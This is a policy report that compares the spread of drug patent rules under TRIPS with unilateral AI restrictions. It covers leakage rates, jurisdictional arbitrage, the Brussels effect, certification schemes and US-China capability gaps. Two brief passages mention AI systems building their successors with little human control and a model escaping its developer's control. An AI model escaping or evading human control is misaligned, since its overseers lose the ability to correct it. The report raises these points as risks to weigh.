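# What Drug Patent Rules Suggest About AI Restrictions Made by One Country Alone

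## How drug patents and AI rules work across borders

A unilateral restriction is a rule that one country, or one bloc such as the European Union, imposes without agreement from the others. Several governments now have such rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and some of them bind frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Some people think the restricted work moves to a country without the rule, so the first country loses an industry and nobody is safer. Others think a large country's rule spreads, because foreign companies want its customers and foreign governments copy its laws.

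The history of drug patents provides about 150 years of evidence on a similar question. Some countries granted and enforced patents on drugs, while others granted none and built industries on copying drugs invented by foreign companies. In 1994 the governments founding the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets trade rules for its members, adopted TRIPS, an agreement on patents and other intellectual property that made drug patents nearly universal.

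### Drug patents

A patent lets an inventor stop other people from using an invention for a limited time. In exchange, the inventor must publish a description clear enough for a skilled person to carry out the invention. Under the WTO's TRIPS agreement, the owner of a patented product may prevent others from making, using, offering for sale, selling or importing it. A patent does not give permission to sell the product. A company with a patent on a drug must still test the drug and win a regulator's approval before patients can buy it, according to the WTO fact sheet *TRIPS and pharmaceutical patents* (2006).

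Each country, or in some cases a region, runs its own patent system, and its patents have force only inside its borders. *Patent law*, a page from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and related rights, attributes this to sovereignty, since each nation regulates inventions by its own standards. If a company patents a drug in the United States but not in India, anyone may make and sell the drug in India. The American patent also forbids importing the drug, however, so the Indian copy cannot lawfully be imported into the United States without the owner's consent.

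A product patent covers the drug itself and blocks copies however a rival makes them, while a process patent covers only one way of making it. Chemists can often make the same molecule in several ways, so if a company holds only a process patent, a rival can work out another method and sell an identical pill. Process patents are also hard to enforce, since the owner cannot see inside the rival's factory. TRIPS eases that problem by allowing a court to make the rival prove that its process is different.

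A generic is a copy of a drug, sold by a firm other than the originator. It is legal where no valid patent blocks it, for example after the patent expires. Some countries also let generic makers use a patented drug before the patent expires to get regulatory approval, so they can start selling as soon as the patent ends.

Governments can also override a patent by issuing a compulsory licence, which allows someone to make the patented product without the owner's consent, in return for a payment. Under TRIPS, the applicant must normally first ask the owner for a licence on reasonable terms, though a government can skip that step in a national emergency. The licence must mainly supply the home market. This limit made compulsory licences hard to use for countries without drug factories, so in 2003 WTO members agreed to let generic makers elsewhere export to them under licence. *Investments in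 Pharmaceuticals Before and After TRIPS* (Kyle and McGahan, 2011) notes that governments had rarely issued compulsory licences, and mainly for HIV drugs, in countries such as Brazil, Thailand and Zambia.

TRIPS sets minimum standards for national patent laws, but each country still grants its own patents. Every member must offer patents on products and processes in all fields of technology, including drugs, and the patents must last at least 20 years from filing. Rich countries had until 1996 to comply and developing countries until 2000, but developing countries without product patents on drugs could wait until 2005 to introduce them. In the meantime, those countries had to accept patent applications and store them in a "mailbox". Thirteen members, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and India, reported mailboxes to the WTO. In 2015, WTO members extended the poorest countries' deadline for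 protecting drug patents to 2033 (*World's poorest countries don't need to protect drug patents until 2033*, The Pharmaceutical Journal). Those countries have until July 2034 to comply with most of the rest of the agreement (United Nations, 2021). Countries must accept TRIPS to join the WTO and get its trade privileges, a condition that rich countries secured in hard bargaining.

### Restrictions on AI

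Unilateral AI restrictions differ in what they cover. Some apply to developers working in the country that makes the rule, such as the US government's June 2026 order on the models of Anthropic, an American frontier developer. Market-access conditions apply to whatever a company sells in a territory, wherever the company made it. The EU AI Act, for example, covers foreign companies that put AI systems on the European market. Export restrictions control what leaves a country. Since October 2022, the United States has limited exports to China of chipmaking equipment and the most powerful AI chips, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

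A drug patent combines two kinds of rule. Its ban on making the drug works like a rule on producers at home, and its ban on importing and selling the drug works like a market-access condition. An AI rule may have only one of these parts. If a country forbids its own developers to train a certain kind of model but has no rule about foreign models, its citizens may use a foreign one over the internet.

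### Getting around a rule

Jurisdictional arbitrage means avoiding a rule by using a place where it does not apply. Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), compares it to merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to escape a king's tax. Marwala's concern is that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome will move their work to a country with fewer, and that avoiding safety rules will become a competitive advantage. The essay describes this mechanism without measuring how often it happens. Arbitrage takes three forms, and drug makers could use each of them:

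- **Relocation:** a firm bound by a rule moves itself to another country. A generic maker would be relocating if it closed its factory in a country where a patent blocks its product and opened one in a country with no such patent. It would still be unable to ship the copies back, so the move would pay only if it had enough customers elsewhere.
- **Displacement:** the restricted activity grows abroad in the hands of other firms, and nobody has to move. India granted no patents on drug products before TRIPS, as the MSF Access Campaign of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières points out. Indian firms could therefore make copies that patents blocked in the United States and Europe.
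- **Offshoring a step:** a firm stays where it is, does the restricted step abroad and brings the result home. A drug maker facing a process patent could run the patented process in a country where the patent has no force and import the finished drug. TRIPS closes part of this route, because the owner of a process patent can also block imports of a product that a rival obtained "directly" by the process. Lawyers can still argue over what counts as direct when the foreign ingredient goes through further steps.

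The same forms could occur in AI. A developer could move its headquarters and staff abroad. A foreign rival could train a model that the home developer is barred from training. Or the home developer could rent a data centre abroad, train the model there and offer it to customers at home.

The home country loses something different under each form. With relocation, it loses the firm, the jobs and taxes that came with it, and the government's power to inspect it. With displacement, the firm stays, but its foreign rivals get a chance to expand. With offshoring, the country keeps the firm and much of the benefit but loses control over the dangerous step.

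The size of the problem depends on the leakage rate, the share of an activity stopped at home that reappears abroad. If a rule stops ten training projects and foreign developers start four that they would not otherwise have run, the rate is 0.4. The rule has still cut the total by six, though counting only the four new projects could make it look like a failure.

The rule in a country's law may also differ from the rule people there follow. A parliament can pass a patent act while its courts take years to hear a case, and a government can pass an AI law and hire no inspectors. Kyle and McGahan had trouble determining exactly when each country complied with TRIPS because the agreement had exceptions and governments changed how they interpreted and enforced it. A company that wants to sell in another country may also follow that country's rule even though its own government never adopted it.

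### Copying and inventing

Drug patents and AI safety rules correspond to each other as follows.

| | Drug patent | AI safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted activity | Making, using, selling or importing the drug without the owner's consent | Training, publishing or selling a model in a way the rule forbids |
| Who must obey | Everyone but the owner and its licensees; in practice, mostly generic makers | AI developers, above all frontier developers |
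| Who gains from a haven | Generic makers there, and patients who pay less | Rival developers there, and developers that move there |
| Who enforces | The patent owner, by suing | Usually a government agency |
| Who suffers from evasion | The patent owner, through lost sales; perhaps future patients, if research falls | The public, possibly in many countries, if a dangerous model does harm |

The most important difference, shown in the top row, is that a patent restricts copying in order to reward invention, whereas a safety rule restricts the inventor. Copying a drug costs far less than inventing one. Kyle and McGahan cite an estimate of $400 million to $500 million for the average new drug in the 1990s, with four to ten years from the start of a project to its launch. A country without drug patents could therefore let foreign companies pay for invention and build its own industry by copying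 their drugs. Those companies kept inventing because they could still charge high prices in countries that had drug patents.

By contrast, if an AI safety rule stops the leading developers from taking some step, developers in a haven from that rule have nothing to copy and must be able to take the step themselves. They can still copy what the leaders have already done. They can build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run, or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. These methods help followers catch up with the leaders, but it is much less certain that they would let followers overtake leaders who had stopped. That depends partly on how close behind the followers are.

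Drug patents and AI safety rules are also enforced differently. A patent owner loses money with every illegal copy, so it has good reason to search for copiers and sue them. The people an AI safety rule protects mostly do not know which models put them at risk, so officials have to find violations.

### Who leads in AI

American companies lead in AI in December 2026, and Chinese companies are the closest followers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was the strongest publicly available model on 3 December, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). Raschka used an index that scores models from different years on one scale. For each leading open-weight model, he found the date when a public proprietary model (one whose developer keeps the parameters private) first reached the same score.

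The best open-weight model on this measure is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which scored 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. It was about 93 days behind an earlier Claude model that had also reached 337. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the parameters on 4 November, and it widened because no stronger open-weight model was released. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case open-weight models are further behind the true frontier.

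Other measures give somewhat larger gaps. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a gap of four to seven months in cyber skills, which matter to governments because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

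The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged China to be further behind than the British tests did. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the two Chinese models in the British tests, about eight months behind the leading American models across cybersecurity, software, mathematics, natural science and abstract reasoning, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The two agencies tested different skills, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer than any model either of them examined. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

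## The case that one country's rules push AI development elsewhere

Chinese developers are only months behind American ones, so many people in the US government and the AI industry think China would take the lead if the United States restricted its own developers. Some conclude that the United States should avoid such restrictions. Others want safety rules but think the United States must first hold China back or persuade it to accept the same limits.

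### Who makes the argument

At an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to The Hill's *Vance rips ‘excessive’ AI regulation at Paris summit*. He said the future of AI would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025).

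Other officials named China as the rival. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, wrote that President Biden's order on AI had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same. His own answer was "Obviously not." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a long critique of the argument by a law professor at Peking University, quotes both statements.

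Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants safety rules but accepts this argument. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, he said opponents of American safety laws argue that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, and he called that argument "absolutely correct." One law can bind every Western company, so each knows the others must follow it too, but no law binds both the United States and China. Amodei proposed widening the American lead with export controls on chips so that developers would have time for safety work. With a two-year lead, he suggested, they could use six months to make their models safe. He admitted that this might not work. Most of the gaps that researchers measured in 2026 were three to eight months, so a six-month delay would now use up most or all of the lead.

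By the summer of 2026, many AI researchers wanted to slow down but feared doing it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that no laboratory could slow down alone. Laboratories and policymakers also feared that the United States would cede the frontier to China if it slowed down alone, which the petitioners saw as a reason to seek an agreement. Axios likened the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back.

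OpenAI made a different argument, about where companies choose to train models, when the British government consulted in 2025 on whether developers could train on copyrighted works without permission. The options ranged from leaving the law alone to requiring a licence in every case, according to the UK government's *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence*. In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), OpenAI asked for a broad exception and opposed letting copyright owners opt out. It wrote that companies decide where to train "based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance", and that expensive compliance would give them reasons to train elsewhere. It expected investment and researchers to follow. It also said developers would probably "deprioritize the market" if Britain demanded more disclosure than other countries. OpenAI was lobbying for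 the law it preferred, and the rule at issue protected copyright owners, not public safety.

### What has to be true

The argument depends on four claims:

- The rule costs developers enough to change what they do.
- The restricted activity can move.
- Another country will host it.
- The lead that the first country loses matters.

The burden on developers depends on the rule. OpenAI objected to the copyright opt-out partly because developers adjust their models often and would each time have to check which owners had newly reserved their rights, remove those owners' works and retrain. A ban on training would be a far greater burden because developers would lose the model.

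Whether an activity can move depends on what it needs and how the product reaches customers. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, point out that governments can seize physical goods at a port but have more trouble stopping a service that customers reach over the internet. Google, for example, scanned books in the United States, where copyright law has a "fair use" defence, and then offered Google Books to Europeans too. AI training needs large data centres, but a developer can rent them abroad. The London company Stability AI says it does all its training outside Britain, according to Onward's *Permission to learn*, a think-tank report attributing this to British copyright law. Copyright may not be the whole reason, as OpenAI also listed energy costs and planning rules for data centres among the things Britain had to get right. Anthropic warned the US government in 2025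 that American developers might have to move overseas, but the passage Abiri quotes is about energy supply.

OpenAI's submission also discussed how a country could stop firms from moving a step to another country. The government had asked whether it should clarify the status of models trained abroad. OpenAI replied that using British law to restrict lawful activity elsewhere would infringe on other countries' sovereignty. But it expected developers with a European presence to follow whatever standards the EU's AI Office accepted for labeling AI-generated content. A developer that trains abroad to avoid a country's training rules must still follow that country's product rules to sell there.

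Vance's case for keeping the lead was partly military. He told the Paris summit that authoritarian regimes had used AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. Amodei argued that the lead makes caution possible. If the two countries were level, he said, both would keep advancing the technology for its economic and military value, and neither would have time to spare for safety.

### How lenient governments gain

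Lancieri and colleagues model the contest between governments and firms in three steps. A government first regulates conduct inside its own borders, where enforcement is cheapest. Each firm then compares the cost of complying with the cost of evading the rule by moving the activity to a laxer country while still hoping to sell at home. Finally, the government can tolerate the evasion or extend its rule to conduct abroad. Firms may end up complying, evading successfully or leaving the market.

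In a second version of the model, firms can also influence foreign governments by sharing the gains from moving. Suppose a rule costs a firm $50 million a year and moving the work abroad costs $20 million. The firm has $30 million to share with a host country, for instance through salaries and taxes. The host gets part of the gain while other countries bear most of the harm, so it has a reason to relax its rules further to attract more firms. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which offered technology companies low taxes and light regulation within the EU. As more companies came, Ireland had more reason to please them, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands matched its incentives.

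Even so, Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion relatively rare, including among firms with digital products. One reason is that firms expect governments to respond. After a US appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe, Congress passed a law in 2018 that made American companies hand over data wherever they kept it. Lancieri and colleagues base their judgement on cases like this one, not on a count of how often firms evade. Their model covers firms that move their work, but it leaves out displacement, in which foreign rivals expand when a rule holds the home firm back. Amodei and the officials who named China were worried about those rivals.

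They expect a patchwork of national AI rules with occasional cooperation, because governments see leadership in AI as too important to leave to another country's rules. They also see signs of a race to the bottom, such as technology companies citing the innovation race in 2024 to press California's governor to veto a bill on AI safeguards.

### Why countries with small markets choose weak patents

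A country that restricts AI alone can also lose when no firm moves, because foreigners get most of the benefit. Economists worked this out for patents. In *International Protection of Intellectual Property*, Grossman and Lai (2004) asked why rich countries (the North) protect inventions more strongly than poorer ones (the South).

Their starting point is a single country without foreign trade. A longer patent encourages invention, but it also keeps prices high for longer. In Grossman and Lai (2002), an earlier version of the paper, the value *v* of a new patent is

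*v* = (*M* × *π* / *ρ*) × (1 − e^(−*ρτ*))

where *M* is the number of consumers, *π* the yearly profit per consumer, *ρ* the interest rate and *τ* the length of the patent in years. At an interest rate of 5%, a 10-year patent is worth about 7.9 years of profit and a 20-year patent about 12.6. The second ten years add less because the profits are further away. The best patent length is the one at which the gain from the extra inventions just equals the loss from the extra years of high prices.

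In this closed country, a bigger market does not necessarily justify longer patents, because more consumers benefit from each invention but more also pay the high price, and the two effects largely cancel out. Market size matters much more once countries trade, because inventors then earn profits in every country that grants them a patent. Suppose a country has 5% of world demand for new drugs, and every country grants equally long patents. If that country abolishes its patents, inventors lose only 5% of their reward, so invention falls a little, while the country's patients can buy every drug at the price of a copy.

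Grossman and Lai let each government choose its patent length and looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no government wants to change given what the others have chosen. If the North is better at research and its market is at least as large, its patents are longer. This is because a patent does more to encourage invention in a larger market, and because a country that invents little gains from weak patents, since the lost profits belong mostly to foreigners. Adding more countries weakens patents further, since each government counts only its own country's share of the benefit.

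Lai and Yan (2011), in *Would Global Patent Protection be too Weak without International Coordination?*, tested whether this result holds under more realistic assumptions. They allowed for trade barriers, which reduce how much one country's patents benefit foreign firms, and for lobbying, which pushes governments towards longer patents. Either could in principle cancel the free-riding. Using estimates from real data, they still found that patents would be too weak worldwide if governments did not coordinate.

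But small countries do not always free-ride. In *Intellectual Property Rights Protection and Trade* (2015), Auriol, Biancini and Paillacar studied 112 countries over 45 years and found a U-shaped pattern. Small and poor countries protected patents to get access to rich countries' markets, while large emerging countries tended to use foreign technology to supply their own people. India, which built a generic drug industry without product patents, fits the second group.

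### When restricting alone pays

AI safety rules raise a similar problem. The country that restricts its developers pays most of the cost, while people everywhere benefit if the rule prevents a disaster. The following test is an original simplification and not part of Grossman and Lai's model. A country gains from restricting alone if

*s* × *B* × (1 − *λ*) > *c*

Here *B* is the benefit to the whole world if none of the restricted activity reappears abroad, *s* is the country's share of that benefit, *λ* is the leakage rate and *c* is the cost to the country.

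If *B* = 100 and *c* = 20, a large country with 40% of the benefit (*s* = 0.4) gains 40 when nothing leaks, twice the cost. If half the activity reappears abroad, it gains 20, which only covers the cost. The rule therefore has a net benefit for this country only if the leakage rate is below 0.5.

A small country with 5% of the benefit (*s* = 0.05) gains at most 5, so paying 20 is never worthwhile, even if preventing arbitrage eliminated all leakage. The country needs others to share the cost or adopt the rule too.

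The world would gain from the rule when 100 × (1 − *λ*) is more than 20, or when leakage is below 0.8. If leakage is between 0.5 and 0.8, the rule is good for the world but bad for the large country acting alone. That country would then have a reason to restrict only if other countries compensated it or joined in.

The large country's lost lead is a further loss that grows with leakage. If the country would lose another 30 with all the activity abroad, and proportionally less with only part of it abroad, the rule is worthwhile only when leakage is below about 0.29. The leakage rate should also reflect how dangerous the projects are, not just how many there are. If foreign developers take fewer precautions, four projects abroad could be as risky as eight at home.

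### Do leads last, and do rules slow firms?

Abiri argues that the case for deregulation rests on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead in AI lasts, that rules greatly slow firms down, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

Abiri cites Stanford's *AI Index* to show how quickly a lead can shrink. In a public ranking based on users' votes, the best American model was 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7% ahead in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri argues that leads shrink because training gets cheaper, developers publish their models and researchers change jobs. He concludes that a country that drops its safeguards accepts lasting risks for a few months'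 advantage.

The 2026 measurements partly support him. The American lead is still short, but China has not caught up on most tests. The disagreement is over how much a lead of a few months matters. It may matter more than it did in 2024 if AI speeds up its own development. In June 2026, Axios reported, Anthropic warned that AI systems might be close to creating the next generation of AI with little human control. The first developer to reach that point might pull further ahead. Fast catching-up also weakens the case for one country restricting AI alone, because a capability it holds back may soon appear in another country.

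Abiri's discussion of the burden of rules begins with China, which has required security assessments for public generative AI services since 2023. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. Developers who leave the United States for China would therefore not escape regulation. But the delay is also evidence that rules can slow a developer.

Abiri's other evidence comes from outside AI. A British scheme that lets financial firms test products under a regulator's supervision cut the time to approval by 40%. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in recent years. Both examples compare a faster regulator with a slower one, so they are little evidence of how firms would do with no regulator. A review of 58 studies is more relevant, and Abiri reads it as showing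 that environmental rules encourage innovation. He accepts that badly designed rules do harm, and cites the American banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most.

These cases concern rules that make firms test, report or wait for approval. A rule that stopped American developers from training new models for six months would slow them down however well officials designed it. Whether it was worthwhile would depend on how much of that training foreign developers did instead, and on what the United States lost from the delay.

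## The case that a leading country's rules reach abroad

Other countries may be less free to ignore a rule than the leakage argument assumes. Foreign companies may obey a large country's rule in order to sell there, and foreign developers may slow down because they build on the work of the developers the rule restricts.

### How a large market spreads a rule

Companies sometimes apply one country's rule to everything they sell. In *The Brussels Effect*, the law professor Anu Bradford (2012) argued that the EU can set rules for much of world commerce in this way, without treaties or other governments' cooperation. The idea extends the "California effect", in which companies must meet California's strict consumer and environmental rules to sell there, and many find it cheaper to meet them everywhere. Scholars call the Brussels effect *de facto* when companies follow EU rules abroad by choice,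 and *de jure* when other governments pass similar laws.

Bradford set out five conditions for the effect in *Exporting Standards* (2014):

- The market is large, so a foreign company loses more by leaving than by complying. An EU directive on scrapped cars changed little for American car makers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, but Japanese and Korean makers adapted to it.
- The government has the expertise to write rules and the power to shut out companies that break them.
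- The government prefers strict rules. A company that meets the strictest rule usually meets the laxer ones too. Until the 1980s the United States had the strictest consumer and environmental rules, and European companies adjusted to those.
- The rule covers something that cannot easily move, such as consumers. A tax on financial trades may drive the trading to another city, but people who live in Europe will go on shopping there.
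- Companies find it costly or impossible to follow different rules in different countries.

In a 2021 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford said the last condition is the most important in the theory. Following different rules in different markets can be too expensive, so Dow Chemical decided to meet the EU's chemicals rules in all its production, wherever it sold the product. The obstacle can also be legal. In 2001 the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, which American regulators had approved, and two companies cannot merge in one country while staying separate in another. Or it can be technical, as when Google had trouble isolating the data it collected in Europe.

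The effect is unlikely where companies can cheaply split their business by market. Car makers build different engines for different emission limits, and a company can give its European staff long holidays and its American staff short ones.

### Would companies apply the EU's AI rules everywhere?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as medical devices and hiring software. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, asked which of these rules companies would follow outside the EU. They reasoned that a company already selling a compliant version in the EU would also sell it elsewhere if

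*R*₁ − *V*₁ > *R*₂ − *V*₂ − *F* − *D*

Here *R*₁ is the revenue outside the EU from the compliant version and *R*₂ is the revenue from a laxer one. *V*₁ and *V*₂ are the compliance costs that grow with sales of each version, *F* is the fixed cost of making the laxer version comply with other countries' rules, and *D* is the cost of maintaining two versions.

Suppose a company would earn $100 million abroad from the compliant version, after compliance costs, and $108 million from the laxer one, and ignore *F*. If maintaining a second version costs $15 million, the company does better selling the compliant version everywhere. If it costs $3 million, the company will sell the laxer version abroad.

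For AI, *D* depends largely on how early in development the two versions must diverge. A developer can add a notice saying "you are talking to an AI" late in development, for European users alone. But a rule about training data may require the developer to train a second model. Siegmann and Anderljung call this kind of split "early forking".

They expected companies to follow the rules for some high-risk products abroad too, especially the duties on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity. They expected the notices to have a weak effect and bans probably none, because a ban takes a product off the EU market and leaves no compliant version to sell elsewhere. They were unsure about general-purpose models, which the draft did not class as high-risk. They thought the rules would have less influence in China than in the United States, because China's biggest technology companies mostly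 sold at home or already made separate products for foreigners. That point is weaker now that Chinese developers publish open-weight models worldwide.

Siegmann and Anderljung also thought other governments would copy parts of the Act. Governments might do so because they admired the EU's rules, encountered them in international standards bodies or faced trade conditions. Companies that already complied might lobby their own governments for the same rule, to burden rivals that did not export. But Siegmann and Anderljung knew of only one EU rule that had spread through such lobbying, an environmental management scheme. A copied law may have little effect, too. More than a dozen countries followed the EU's 1985 directive on liability for faulty products, which had led to little litigation in the EU itself.

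When the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, its member governments declared that it could set a global standard. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, a scholarly article, traces that claim to Bradford's theory. So far other governments have copied the EU's topics more than its rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty, which include the EU, address the same four functions in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen define the models they regulate, but only the EU and South Korea define them by a property of the model and add a numerical threshold. The shared topics may come as much from international guidelines as from the EU.

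The EU has also retreated from its own rules. In July 2026 it postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*. Siegmann and Anderljung thought these duties were the most likely to spread, so their main forecast remains untested. PISM's *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, a commentary from a Polish foreign-policy institute, blames this retreat on pressure from the United States and its technology companies and expects the EU to lose influence over global standards. Kamath and Teevan, in *Beyond the ‘Brussels effect’*, think the EU can keep its influence by writing standards with countries such as India, Brazil and Japan.

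### Why drug patents did not spread this way

Bradford's conditions help explain why drug patents needed a treaty, though applying them to patents is this report's own idea. Before TRIPS, the United States met four of the five conditions. It was a large market, its courts enforced patents, its patent law was strict, and its patients could not easily move. It did not meet the fifth, because a drug maker could obey American patents in America and ignore them everywhere else.

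One Indian factory could make copies for patients at home and drugs with expired American patents for export, so *D* was close to zero. *R*₁ was also zero, because a firm that obeys someone else's patent has no version of the drug to sell. In this respect a patent resembles the bans in the AI Act. A rule on factory cleanliness would be harder to follow for one market only, since the same production line may serve every market.

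Bradford expects the EU to seek treaties when its companies export to countries that market forces do not push to adopt its rules. American and European drug companies were in that position. They wanted to sell patented drugs in countries where local firms made copies, and many of those firms did not depend on American customers. After trade pressure in the 1980s, rich countries made drug patents a condition of WTO membership.

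Many AI rules are just as easy to follow only in the country that made them. A developer can show a notice, switch off a feature or refuse a request according to the user's country. If one country requires a three-month assessment before release, the developer can start selling everywhere else without waiting.

Safety testing falls in between. Once a developer has tested a model for one market, it can reuse the results in others at little cost, and it may prefer to ship the same safeguards everywhere. If the safeguards make the model less useful, though, it has a reason to keep a laxer version for other countries. Rules on training data are harder to follow in only one country, because that would mean paying for a second training run. Rules against publishing a model's parameters are also harder to follow in only one country, because a developer that publishes them in one country has in effect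 published them in all. A foreign developer can still ignore these rules if it has no business in the country that made them.

A limit on training is the AI rule most like a patent. If a country forbids its developers to train models above some level, developers that obey have no such models to offer anyone. If the country also bans foreign models above that level, foreign developers lose its customers but can still train such models and sell them elsewhere. Losing a large market might make that unprofitable, but a government that wants the model for its army may not care about the lost sales.

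### Making trade depend on a country's own rules

A country could close this gap by checking the seller's country instead of the product. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. The scheme would work as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards and set up the organization.
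2. Each country writes the standards into its own law. In one version, regulators would license large training runs, the companies that carry them out and big data centres. The proposal suggests starting points of 10²⁴ computing operations for a training run and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre, and it expects the first figure to change.
3. The organization audits each country's laws and checks whether its regulators can enforce them. Countries that pass get a certificate. A small country could ask the organization to monitor its companies for it.
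4. Participating countries ban imports of goods if AI from an uncertified country went into making them. They can also refuse to export chips and models to such countries.
5. As an option, a country must adopt these trade bans itself to keep its certificate.

The fifth step deals with a common weakness of treaties. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement also hurts the country that does it, so each government hopes another will act. Under this scheme, a government that failed to enforce the bans would risk losing its own certificate. Governments would therefore enforce the bans by default, and would have to work together to avoid doing so.

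The audits resemble those of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its assessors examine a country's laws, then judge whether the authorities achieve 11 defined outcomes in practice. The FATF puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey" or "black" list. Banks and governments elsewhere then treat dealings with those countries as riskier, so being listed harms a country even though the FATF cannot fine it.

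Shipping and aviation are examples involving physical goods. The International Maritime Organization audits countries, and ports may detain or turn away ships from countries that fall short. The US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if the country does not meet international safety standards.

AI would be harder to police at the border. A port official can see which country's flag a ship flies, but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design an imported pump. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products. They also worry that inspectors could learn developers' secrets, and that the great powers have less in common on AI than on aviation safety. If one key market left, others might follow and the scheme could collapse.

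They cite a study which found that treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their aims. But governments may attach trade provisions mainly to the treaties they care about most, so the provisions may explain only part of the difference. Countries would also have less to lose than under TRIPS. A country that refused to grant drug patents put its general trading privileges at risk, while a country that refused certification would lose trade only in AI, chips and goods made with AI. That loss would grow as more industries used AI.

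Governments have made little use of ordinary trade agreements to spread AI rules. Kushe and Mugdha (2025), in *Why Free Trade Agreements are the Best Bet*, think a global AI treaty is unlikely and want countries to put binding AI rules in bilateral deals. They report that only 2% of regional trade and digital economy agreements had an explicit AI provision by October 2025, and most of those only promised cooperation.

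Trade pressure can also weaken rules. When the European Commission proposed to delay parts of the AI Act, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that this was not enough. He said relief from American tariffs on steel and aluminium would depend on further digital reforms, according to *Is the Brussels Effect Fading*, from the American think tank CEPA. In the patent negotiations the United States wanted other countries to adopt its stricter rule, but here it used its market to push for a laxer one.

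### When followers build on the leader's work

A country might slow foreign developers without influencing their governments if those developers depend on the work of its own developers. The 2026 newsletter essay *America First* starts from two common claims about China that seem to conflict. One is that China would overtake the United States if American developers slowed down. The other is that Chinese developers have kept up by copying American models, partly through distillation. If the second claim is right, Chinese developers would have less to copy once the Americans slowed, and they might slow down too. The United States could then slow AI progress worldwide without a treaty.

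The essay supports building the tools for a slowdown but not an immediate global one. It concedes that its argument is speculative, without much evidence, and that Chinese developers have invented techniques that American ones now use. It would help to measure what share of each new foreign model's abilities comes from publicly available American models. The essay cites a rough estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K3, but there is no established method.

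An original example shows why the proportion matters. Suppose a follower stays six months behind the leader, and the leader then stops for a year. For the first six months, the follower can copy better models until it catches up. After that, it must rely on its own research.

| Share of the follower's progress that came from copying | Follower's lead at the end of the year | Share of the lost year of progress that the follower makes up |
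|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 months | 0.50 |
| 30% | 4.2 months | 0.35 |
| 70% | 1.8 months | 0.15 |
| 100% | None | 0 |

The last column is a leakage rate. In the earlier example of a large country that also feared losing its lead, restricting alone was worthwhile only if leakage stayed below about 0.29. By that standard, the stop is worthwhile if 70% of the follower's progress comes from copying, but not if only 30% does. A longer stop would raise the leakage rate in every row except the last, because the follower would be ahead for more of the time.

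The follower catches up in every row, so dependence does not protect the leader's advantage. *America First* suggests that American companies could keep the country's lead by slowing the release of new abilities much more than their private research. Followers would then have less to copy. But this would give little protection against dangers that arise inside the laboratories, such as a model that escapes its developer's control.

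Chips are another form of dependence, but slowing American AI developers would not reduce China's supply of them and might even leave more for other buyers. The United States would have to restrict chip exports as well.

### Whether followers can learn to do without

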